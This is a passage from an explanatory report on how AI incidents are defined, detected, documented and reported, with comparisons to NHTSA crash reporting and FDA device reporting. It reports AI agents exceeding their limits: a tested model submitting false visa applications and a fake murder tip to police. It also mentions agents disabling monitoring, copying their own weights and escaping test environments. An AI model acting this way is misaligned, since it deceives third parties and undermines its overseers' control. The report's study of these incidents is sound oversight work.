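"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. If a web page contains a hidden line telling an agent to email its files to a stranger, and the agent complies, it has followed an instruction from an adversary. The agencies therefore treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, and do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat actions that result from an intentional backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that someone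 planted in the model, the same way.

Excluding prompt injections from control incidents makes sense because the two need different fixes. After a prompt injection, a security team can look for the attacker, block the source and filter what the agent reads. When an agent acts without being told to, there is no attacker, and the fault lies in the model, its instructions or the barriers around it. Counting both as control incidents would make it harder to tell whether agents themselves were becoming more reliable.

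The rule can be hard to apply, particularly early in an investigation. The first sign of trouble may be a single odd action in a log, and investigators have to check everything the agent read before they can rule out an injection. Deciding the "primary cause" also takes judgement when a case is mixed. For example, an injected line might tell the agent to copy one file, and the agent might then switch off its monitoring on its own initiative.

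As worded, the definition is also unclear about ordinary users. A customer who innocently asks a shop's agent for a refund above the agent's limit is neither the operator nor an adversary. If the agent pays the refund, the definition doesn't settle whether anyone instructed it to.

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a network block had stopped Anthropic's model from reaching the State Department's site, that would probably have been a control near miss. In hospitals and aviation, "near miss" means that somebody nearly got hurt, whereas here it means that control nearly failed. A harmless event can therefore be a full control incident but only a near miss in a harm-based scheme, so adding up near misses from both kinds of scheme gives a meaningless total.

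Control incidents and cyber incidents overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions, the AI company has had a control incident and the other company has had a cyber incident. Either can also occur alone. A thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password causes a cyber incident with no agent involved. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain, such as agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

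The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest, because the legal definition of a cyber incident includes violations of security and acceptable use policies. If a company's security policy forbids agents to operate machinery unsupervised, an agent that moves a robot arm on its own has arguably also caused a cyber incident, even though no data was in danger.

### The visa applications under each definition

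Under the OECD definition, the visa applications were not an incident. Anthropic was developing and using an AI system, so the required link to AI exists, but none of the harms in the definition apply. Nobody was hurt, no infrastructure stopped working, and no law protecting anyone's rights was obviously broken. Somebody may have spent time setting the forms aside, but if that counted as harm to a community, most spam would count too. The filings could be a hazard, because processed applications might have taken up staff time or interview appointments that real applicants needed.

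The AI Incident Database could accept the case as near harm, but its editors would have to judge how close it came to causing harm. The applications were incomplete, so harm was unlikely if the department never processes incomplete forms. The ISO draft's wording is easier to satisfy because submitting false applications to a government can result in harm.

It is least certain whether the visa filings count under the legal definition of a cyber incident. By the State Department's account, they did not compromise any system, and Hoefer points out that they were not a conventional intrusion. They may still qualify under the part of the definition about rules. The White House task force on advanced AI described the incidents that Anthropic reported to it as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". If that description fits the visa filings, they violated the law or the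 website's rules and therefore qualify. But fraud ordinarily requires intent to deceive, and it is unclear whose intent that would be when a model acts without its operator's knowledge.

NIST's two categories from May both exclude the case, since nobody attacked the model and no harm followed. The control incident definition fits it best. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and the practice copy implied that it should not use the real form. The only doubt is over the word "significant", and 20 submissions to a government department seem significant enough. The model was less advanced than Anthropic's best, but this does not rule the case out. The agencies wrote their practices mainly for organisations with highly capable agents, but their definition of an agent covers systems that pursue a goal and act autonomously, with no minimum level of ability.

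These filings would not be subject to the narrower legal reporting thresholds in the EU and California, which mostly involve death, serious harm or catastrophic risk.

### A stolen model and a biased hiring tool

Suppose a thief breaks into a developer's servers and copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. This is a cyber incident because it breaches the confidentiality of valuable information, and Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI. Under the OECD definition, it is probably not an AI incident until the thief uses the copy to hurt someone, because the developer's loss of property came from the theft rather than from the model's development, use or malfunction.

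If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions, the developer would face much the same loss. The event would then be a control incident, and very likely a cyber incident too.

An employer uses software to rank job applicants, and for a year it marks down older people, though nobody has attacked it. The OECD definition covers this under its clause on rights, and the AI Incident Database and the ISO draft would cover it too. It isn't a control incident, because the software stayed within the task its operator set.

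The age discrimination case is also not a cyber incident on any ordinary reading. The statute's phrase "violation of law" could in theory cover it, but the definition exists to protect information and systems, and a security team would not expect to receive such a case.

| Definition | Visa applications | Stolen model | Biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | No | Not until someone causes harm with it | Yes |
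| AI Incident Database | Possibly, as near harm | Probably, as harm to property | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 25870 draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber incident (SP 800-61r3) | Arguable | Yes | No, on an ordinary reading |
| AI cybersecurity incident (NIST, May 2026) | No | Yes | No |
| AI-induced incident (NIST, May 2026) | No | No | Yes, unless NIST narrows the scope |
| Control incident (October 2026) | Yes | No, if a person took it | No |

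The qualification about the hiring tool could affect many people. Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST might limit AI-induced incidents to harms such as those to national security and public safety. The hiring tool would then fall outside every federal category in the table, even though it is the only one of the three cases in which members of the public have certainly lost something.

### Questions the definitions leave open

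Some harms are tiny for each person but large in total. If a shop's pricing assistant overcharges 400,000 customers by 50 cents each, they lose $200,000 together, and hardly any of them will complain. A threshold based on the worst individual loss would exclude this case, while one based on the total loss would count many trivial glitches as incidents. The OECD definition sets no minimum for either. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such widespread harm as an open problem, and note that companies may be unable to detect diffuse effects without reports from the people affected. A rejected applicant, for example, sees only one rejection, and only someone with the whole year's rankings can see the pattern. The most sensible record would include the number of people affected and the typical and worst losses.

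How to count a recurring fault is also unclear. The 20 visa applications could be one incident, two (one for each month) or 20. The phrase "series of events" in the OECD's definition permits a count of one. A single entry listing every date works best for preventing a recurrence, because it shows that the May application came months before the other 19. But it could also make a fault that occurred 20 times look no worse than one that occurred once.

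Counting incidents is harder when many companies use the same model. A flaw that affects fifty banks is one fault for the vendor and a separate incident for each bank. Published totals need careful reading for the same reason. McGregor's figure of 6,173, for example, is a count of reports, and several reports can describe the same incident.

Misuse that breaks a provider's rules is even harder to classify. Most AI companies forbid customers to use their models for fraud, so asking a chatbot to write a scam letter violates their acceptable use policies. Under a literal reading of the definition, that request could count as a cyber incident even if the chatbot refuses. NIST's proposal treats misuse as AI-induced, so it would count only once someone was harmed.

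McGregor counts it as a security incident when someone gets a company's hosted model to serve a request it is not supposed to serve. This rule works for hosted models, where the provider can see that its safeguards failed, but it does not help with models that people run on their own computers with the safeguards removed. McGregor also says the number of misuse cases is "approaching an infinity", so counting each one may soon be impractical, whichever category it belongs to.

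Many of these disputes would matter less with an agreed severity scale, because organisations could record events broadly and act only on the serious ones. No such scale exists yet for control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA name two factors in severity: what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. They advise organisations to devise their own scoring, and they list severity scores as future work.

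An incident's severity ranking can depend on whether it is judged by the damage or by what the agent did. The visa applications had almost no effect, so they would rank near the bottom of a scale based on damage. They would rank a good deal higher on a scale based on the agent's actions, because it repeatedly made false submissions to a foreign affairs ministry. Anthropic judged the behaviours it disclosed in October significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The White House task force, responding to the same disclosure, called notification a "critical national security obligation".

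The task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents without defining an incident or setting a minimum severity. A company using the ISO draft's definition would have to report a practice form that went astray once, but one using the OECD's could have left all 20 visa applications unreported.

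## Detecting an incident, keeping evidence and deciding to notify

An organisation can apply a definition of an incident only to events it notices, and if it notices one late, it may already have deleted the evidence. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages, that cover incidents involving AI agents from preparation to public disclosure.

| Stage | Practices |
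|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build readiness among staff and across the organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve the barriers around agents before restarting them |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

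The agencies draw on established cybersecurity methods but add to them because AI agents act on their own and are nondeterministic, meaning that the same instructions can lead to different actions. In the preparation stage, the agencies advise companies to give agents clear written limits and to rehearse incidents, including the reporting. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the agencies also want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks.

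Hale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices apply especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. However, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses "super intelligence" to adopt them, according to its announcement. A hospital with a scheduling agent could reasonably skip much of the advice on test environments, but it would still need to notice failures, keep evidence and know whom to call.

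### How incidents come to light

Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated detection that AI companies use. Filters and classifiers (models trained to recognise particular kinds of content) check inputs and outputs while a system runs. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine suspicious exchanges afterwards, and periodic reviews of stored logs can reveal patterns that the live checks missed.

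Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the model-testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The federal agencies caution against relying on AI alone. Many of the companies' researchers think that models may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times over the summer. Such a wide range suggests that the companies don't know what share of incidents their monitors catch.

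People cannot check everything. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would get 1,000 false alarms a day and, at ten minutes each, would need about 167 hours to clear them. A less sensitive monitor would save most of that time but miss more real incidents.

People find many of the failures that monitors miss. Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of systemic gaps in automated coverage. It concerns failures in running cloud services, which may include ordinary outages, so the share could be quite different for harmful answers or for agents that exceed their limits. People may well find a larger share of cases such as a polite, fluent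 message sent to the wrong recipient, which is harder for a machine to recognise than an outage.

That makes the inbound reporting channels that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend more important. Of the eleven developers whose public safety policies Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, six clearly describe a reporting channel and eight clearly describe a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The developers may have channels that these policies don't mention. But a bug bounty is a poor substitute for a reporting channel because it attracts security researchers who look for flaws, while a clerk who receives a strange form is unlikely to think of applying.

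The better channels require less of the person reporting. Microsoft's portal accepts anonymous reports, and Anthropic has an email address for safety problems. Anthropic employees can also raise concerns internally, including anonymously, which matters if the first person to notice an incident is a junior tester whose manager designed the test. Sidhu and colleagues note that little work has been done on helping people without technical knowledge report what happened to them.

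None of this would have helped the Philadelphia police, who had no reason to contact an AI company. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case." This read like a message from a person. Only two of the eleven developers, Microsoft and NVIDIA, clearly describe ways to trace a system's output back to its source. A simple remedy might be for agents in tests to include the company's name and a contact address in anything they submit.

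### What investigators need

An ordinary software log typically contains the time, the request, the program's response and any error. That is often enough, because engineers can reproduce a failure by sending the same request to the same version of the program. An agent may behave differently on a second run, and the first run may have produced no error. For example, the false tip was presumably a successful form submission on the police website.

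Investigators of an AI incident need both technical and organisational context, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The technical part covers what users asked, what the agent did, and any changes to its task or permissions. The organisational part covers changes to the system after launch, the safeguards in place, the risks that staff had assumed, and how approval and escalation worked. In the Philadelphia case, the most useful records would have been these:

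| Record | What it can settle | In the Philadelphia case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether an update changed the behaviour | The exact release of Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Instructions | Whether the agent broke a rule or the rules had a gap | The list of forbidden actions, which left out form submissions |
| Material the agent read | Whether somebody planted an instruction in it | The police page, including any hidden text |
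| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other software, such as a browser) | What the agent did, and in what order | Opening the page, filling in the form and sending it |
| Permissions | What the agent could do | Access to the live internet |
| Oversight decisions | Who accepted the risk, and what they knew | Who approved a test on live pages, and how staff handled any alerts |

The evidence listed in the last row is the easiest to lose, because people often make these decisions in meetings or chat messages, outside the system that keeps the logs.

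*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for using these records to find an incident's cause. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the framework draws on human-factors methods, which investigators in other fields use to study human error. It distinguishes system factors (such as training data and learning methods), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection or the tools available to the agent) and cognitive errors (such as misinterpreting a request). It also specifies which activity logs and system information an investigator needs to decide which factors apply.

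Several factors could have contributed to the false tip. Training may have pushed the model too strongly toward completing tasks, and the model may have treated a real form as an exercise. The testers had also given it a live connection and an incomplete list of prohibitions. An investigator could start by checking the saved page for hidden instructions. Finding one would suggest a prompt injection, in which case the event would probably not be a control incident.

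If the page was clean, the investigator could run the same model version many times on an offline copy of the page, with the original instructions. Submitting the form in 45 of 50 runs would show a regular pattern, while submitting it once might reflect a rare misreading. The investigator could then add a line forbidding form submissions and repeat the test. If the submissions stopped, the gap in the instructions was probably the main cause. If they continued, the training would need attention. The investigator could run these tests only if the model version, the instructions and the page had been kept.

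Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends a similar exercise. Its approach, presented in *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), extends NIST's guide to cyber incident response to cover AI. Nimura considers repeating pre-launch tests on the live system insufficient, and wants organisations to recreate incidents from what actually happened. The approach measures readiness by how quickly an organisation can tell that something went wrong and where (observability), and how well it can stop only the affected part (controllability).

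Observability depends on recording the inputs and outputs of each component, not only the final answer. If the bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a mortgage payment is late, the payments database may have supplied the wrong date, or the model may have misstated the right one. A log of the conversation alone would look the same in both cases.

Staff should also be able to explain afterwards why they judged and responded as they did, which in practice requires notes made at the time. But the Japanese document doesn't specifically describe organisational readiness, so an organisation that adopts its approach still has to decide who reviews the notes and who may notify outsiders.

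Different organisations often hold the records needed to reconstruct an incident. The bank has the customer's complaint and its own instructions to the chatbot, while the vendor may be the only one that knows exactly which model version answered. Nimura suggests that organisations share a list of each system's components and their origins. Incidents are even harder to reconstruct when several agents work together, since one may act on a message from another. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' current memory systems may not preserve enough information to trace such a chain.

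People also disagree about who should examine the evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend partnerships with independent outside auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to preserve evidence after a break-in, but the smaller organisations probably have more experience of why a model behaves as it does, so a serious case may need both. After its May workshop, NIST still listed monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work, so companies don't yet have a settled federal standard to follow.

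### Privacy and the cost of full logs

A complete log of an agent's work includes whatever its users typed and whatever the agent read. For the bank's chatbot, that means customers' names, their debts and their reasons for paying late. Replacing the names with codes helps only a little, because a customer who mentions an employer, a street and a recent divorce may still be easy to identify. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data that organisations have tried to anonymise.

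They propose that organisations get users' informed consent or anonymise the data rigorously, and in either case process as little sensitive information as possible. Organisations should also test whether someone could re-identify people, and document where the data goes, for what purpose and for how long. These measures can remove evidence of an incident. For example, a bank that strips payment dates from its logs to protect customers can no longer check whether its chatbot got those dates wrong.

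The privacy objection is weaker for internal tests, the main subject of the federal practices, because no customer is involved. It still applies, since an agent sent to random web pages will read about real people. In the Philadelphia test, for example, the police page was about an actual killing.

Finding the resources to keep records is a problem in every setting. Nimura describes agents that can carry out tasks lasting around ten hours, and a full record of each task takes up storage and somebody's time. Nobody can be certain beforehand which details an investigation will need. Some companies also hesitate to keep candid records for fear of lawsuits.

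The simplest way to limit cost and intrusion is to delete logs after a fixed period, but that period has to be longer than it takes to discover an incident. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the record of the false tip would have disappeared on 17 August, over a month before anyone looked for it. A 90-day limit would have preserved it until 16 October.

A sensible compromise would be to keep complete logs for several months and let only investigators access them. After that, the organisation could keep a smaller record of model versions, instructions, permissions and tool calls, without personal details. Any alert or outside complaint should suspend deletion for the sessions concerned. If an incident surfaced after two years, the complete logs would be gone, but the smaller record would still show which model was running and what it had permission to do.

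### Judging severity early

NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to establish indicators, criteria and severity scores for both near misses and control incidents before any occur. An indicator is a sign of possible trouble, such as an agent sending data to a site outside the test. Criteria determine whether the event counts as an incident, and the score ranks it against others. The agencies say some of their practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, so a low score could affect what a company does next.

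Even the agencies describe the threshold differently. NSA's press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the joint document does not require real-world impacts. A company that worked only from the press release might not record an agent's attempt to disable internal monitoring, although the joint definition is meant to capture this kind of warning.

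Sidhu and colleagues suggest scoring an incident's impact by how many people or systems it affected, how long the disruption lasted and how serious the consequences were. But much of this is unknown in the first hours, and some of it may be available only from the people affected. For example, Anthropic could see from its logs that the model had submitted a tip, but only the police could find out whether a detective had acted on it.

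A company that waits for a reliable severity score before contacting the affected party may wait indefinitely. It should instead assign a provisional score based on what could plausibly have happened, contact that party, and revise the score afterwards. For example, a false lead in a murder case could have sent officers to an innocent person's door, and that possibility is enough to justify calling the recipient of the lead the same day.

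### Event, detection and notification

The Philadelphia case has three dates that a single "date of incident" field would obscure, and a fourth for publication.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submitted the tip | 0 |
| Late September | Anthropic discovered it | About 70 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notified the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its account | 83 |

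The time between an event and its detection reflects how well monitoring works, while the time between detection and notification depends on how quickly people investigate and decide whether to notify. If a company reports only a total, such as 81 days, readers can't tell which stage went wrong.

The start, end and detection dates of an incident can be ambiguous, even when they seem obvious. The European Commission's draft reporting template has fields for all three but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, doesn't formally define them. The false tip might have ended when the model pressed "submit", when the police confirmed that nobody had used it, or when Anthropic cut off live internet access. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reports mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Someone who knew only that the discovery came in late September could then enter an estimated date instead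 of inventing a precise one.

Average detection times can also make a company look worse when it gets better at finding incidents. Suppose a company detects three incidents after one, two and three days, for an average of two days. If it then searches its old logs and finds a fourth that went unnoticed for 70 days, the average rises to 19 days. Publishing the individual delays would avoid penalizing companies for searching for incidents they had missed.

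### Telling those affected, the government and the public

The federal practices list affected parties, government and the public separately, and a company may need to tell each different things. The company usually needs to tell the affected party first, because that party may still be able to prevent harm. In the Philadelphia case, that meant asking the police to check whether anyone had acted on the tip.

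Sidhu and colleagues would limit initial reports to what the reporter can reasonably provide, such as the system involved, how people were using it, the type and rough amount of harm, and the suspected causes. They propose this for formal incident reports, but it also suits a first call to a victim. Both sides then stay in contact. Philadelphia police officials, for example, met Anthropic representatives after learning of the fake homicide tip an AI agent had sent them, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

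A public body can be both an affected party and part of the government, as the State Department was in the case of the visa applications. Staff who process visas need to know which applications to discard. Officials responsible for AI security have a broader interest in whether the same behaviour could affect other agencies or occur in other companies' models, and a message to the visa office might never reach those officials. Telling a city police force does not inform the federal government either, so Anthropic's White House briefing served a separate purpose.

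Anthropic was already planning to publish a report when it contacted the Philadelphia police, according to CBS News. The police had two days' notice and the State Department had one. Two days was enough for the police to search their records and answer reporters' questions with some confidence. A more complicated incident might need more time, and a company has to weigh the affected party's need for time against other organisations' interest in an early warning.

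Anthropic's public account did not name the agencies. This spared them some attention, at least until the press identified them, but readers who had only this account could not ask the agencies whether the impact had really been minimal. A company can reduce this problem by asking the affected party for permission to name it, or by having an outside auditor confirm the main facts.

An organisation that decides all this for the first time during an incident loses days. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that many organisations have well-tested plans for cyber incidents but few have updated them for AI. The drills that the federal agencies recommend would show where such a plan fails. For example, a company could issue a fake alert about a form sent to a hospital and time how long its staff take to find the logs, find someone with authority to notify, and reach the right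 person at the hospital by phone.

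## Road vehicles and medical devices

Regulators long ago set rules for which incidents car makers and medical device manufacturers must report, to whom and by when. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a reporting order specifically for automated driving, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still takes reports about AI-enabled devices on the form it uses for pacemakers and syringes.

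### Reporting a crash

The current version of the road safety order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds only the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include car makers, robotaxi operators and software suppliers. Owners and drivers do not have to report.

The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all of the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash on a public road can be reportable if either kind of system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The 30 seconds matter because a system may hand control back just before impact,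 or the driver may be unsure who is driving.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 calendar days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
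| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. It reports the information it has and files an update the following month if it learns something materially new. This is close to the staged reporting that Wei and Heim suggest for severe AI incidents, but a weakness of the order is that it does not require the company to look for the missing details.

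Triggers this precise leave little room for argument, but they can give a worse injury a later deadline. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report on a collision in Atlanta in October 2026, in which a pickup truck's trailer scraped a stationary robotaxi. The passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries, so Waymo had five days to report. A month earlier, a car had run into the back of another Waymo at a red light, and a passenger alleged a moderate injury. The Machine Record shows that Waymo reported that crash under the monthly rule, presumably because nobody took the passenger to hospital. Still, a company can establish within days whether someone went to hospital, whereas the severity of an injury may be in dispute for months.

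A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its reports on a San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla over reports that arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

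### What NHTSA changed in 2025

Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency extended the deadline to five days. The one-day rule required companies to keep staff available every weekend and holiday, while NHTSA's own follow-up often took several days to begin. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash, before filing the form. Anyone setting deadlines for AI incidents could also consider how soon the regulator can act on a report, since receiving it earlier gains little. However, the argument for a longer deadline depends partly on companies contacting the agency voluntarily, and those with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

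The 2025 version also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only trigger was that a vehicle was towed, and of minor collisions in which another vehicle hit an automated one. Companies no longer file an empty report for a month without crashes, and where several firms share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is normally enough. NHTSA estimates the yearly paperwork at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. The changes make statistics from before and after June 2025 harder to compare, because a fall in reports may reflect the new triggers rather than safer cars.

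In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), most commenters supported an extension but wanted changes, including more detail, independent verification and the removal of Level 2 systems. NHTSA declined all three. It rejected verification because it would delay reports that the agency wants while the evidence is fresh, and kept Level 2 systems because those reports had already informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden. The order was issued in April 2025 and expires after three years, and NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulations.

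### California's separate reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles separately requires companies that test automated vehicles under its permits to report, within 10 days, any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. It has no equivalent of the federal $1,000 threshold, and it posts the reports online.

Testing companies also file a yearly disengagement report. A disengagement occurs when the automated system fails, or when safety requires the test driver to take over. Unlike reports under the federal order, this one includes miles driven, and the press has often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. The ranking is poor evidence of safety because a cautious company that tells its drivers to intervene early will record more disengagements than a reckless one. Companies that test on empty suburban roads will also record fewer than those working in central San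 Francisco. The figures leave out commercial driverless service, which runs under a different permit. In 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagements with data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which depend less on a test driver's judgement.

Companies do some extra work because state and federal reporting requirements overlap. NHTSA encourages states to align their requirements with its own and does not intend to change the federal order to match theirs.

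### Why the totals cannot rank companies

NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year under the current order. About 3,704 would be first reports of Level 2 crashes, which matches what the agency has been receiving. Another 2,810 would be five-day reports and 2,615 would be monthly reports, both for automated driving, and the rest would be updates.

There have been far fewer distinct automated driving crashes so far. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 from July 2021 to June 2025. Crashes of light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, and there were another 434 in the first half of 2025. More robotaxis were on the road each year, so the rise doesn't mean they drove worse.

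Comparing companies' crash records requires knowing how many miles their vehicles drove. If one company has 200 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 50 in 5 million, the first has four times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. Companies do not have to give NHTSA their mileage or fleet size, and the agency says the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The order is meant to give early warning of defects, and NHTSA can ask for mileage if an investigator needs it.

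Uneven data collection distorts the counts further. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. A manufacturer that depends on owners' phone calls may never learn that a crash occurred, or that driver assistance was on. Ranking manufacturers by raw counts would therefore penalise those that detect crashes best. Average detection times can have the same effect.

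When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tried to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers, it excluded most of the incident records. In its comments to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) reports that it excluded 25% of the unique records because the incident was off public roads, a person was driving or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remainder as milder than what people typically report to the police, which left about 165 of every 1,000 records. The institute wants NHTSA to require reporting of monthly mileage by location and to keep one up-to-date record per crash.

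Rear-end collisions are the most common crash in these data, but they are weak evidence that the automated vehicle drove badly. Wiacek found 446 rear-end crashes, and the automated vehicle was in front in 97% of them. In about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle had stopped.

A stationary car can still be at fault. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The public cannot find out why they stopped, because Tesla redacted the reasons. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. An outside engineer would read these fields first. IIHS wants NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole narratives,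 and sees no reason for them to remove road names that other crash databases publish.

NHTSA staff can read the full text, so redaction harms public scrutiny more than it harms enforcement. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about deaths identified that November.

### From four reports to an investigation

The best evidence that the order works is how NHTSA has used it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation into an estimated 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024, citing four crashes reported under the order as the reason. All four happened in poor visibility for the cameras, which was enough to suggest a common fault, although four reports are too few for useful statistics.

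In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The question is whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). By then the agency had nine incidents that might be related, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was looking at six more, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have affected three of the nine if the cars had had it. On 2 July NHTSA asked Tesla for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The crash forms had led the agency to open the case, but it needed its other powers to pursue it, and it was still gathering evidence more than 20 months later.

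A second Tesla investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove against the traffic with Full Self-Driving on. NHTSA knew of 58 incidents when it opened the case, 44 from complaints to the agency and 14 from crash reports and the media. Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash or fire, compared with 11 of the other 14 incidents. The order does not require a report when a car runs a red light and hits nothing, so the agency depended on drivers to report these incidents.

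The same gap appeared when Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses. NHTSA first looked into this after a video from Atlanta, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo recalled the software and told the agency that it had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025. But most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate.

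The school bus case weakens NHTSA's argument against near-miss reports. Requiring a report of every hard brake would overwhelm the agency, but it could instead require reports of a short list of dangerous violations, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm out. This would produce far fewer reports and might have shown sooner that the fix had not worked.

### How device reporting works

The FDA's device reporting regulation requires some near-miss reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities have their own reporting duties.

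| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event needing action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one for which the FDA has asked for fast reports | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
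| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Unlike the voluntary AI frameworks, the rules in the last row require the deployer to report harm to the developer. If a hospital's scanner software contributes to a serious injury, the hospital must write to the company that made it, and the company must then report to the FDA. Hospitals may also report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they do not have to.

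The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and publishes them, without patients' names, in a searchable database long known as MAUDE. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm. The database also lacks a count of devices in use, so, like NHTSA's, it cannot be used to calculate rates. Late reporting is a problem here too. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined over four million manufacturers' reports and found that about 9% had arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event.

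### Searching the database for AI

The report form has codes for software problems but no box for whether a device uses AI. Researchers therefore have to search the database for the names on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which had passed 1,200 entries by mid-2025, and read the matching reports. Three teams have done this for different periods and sets of devices.

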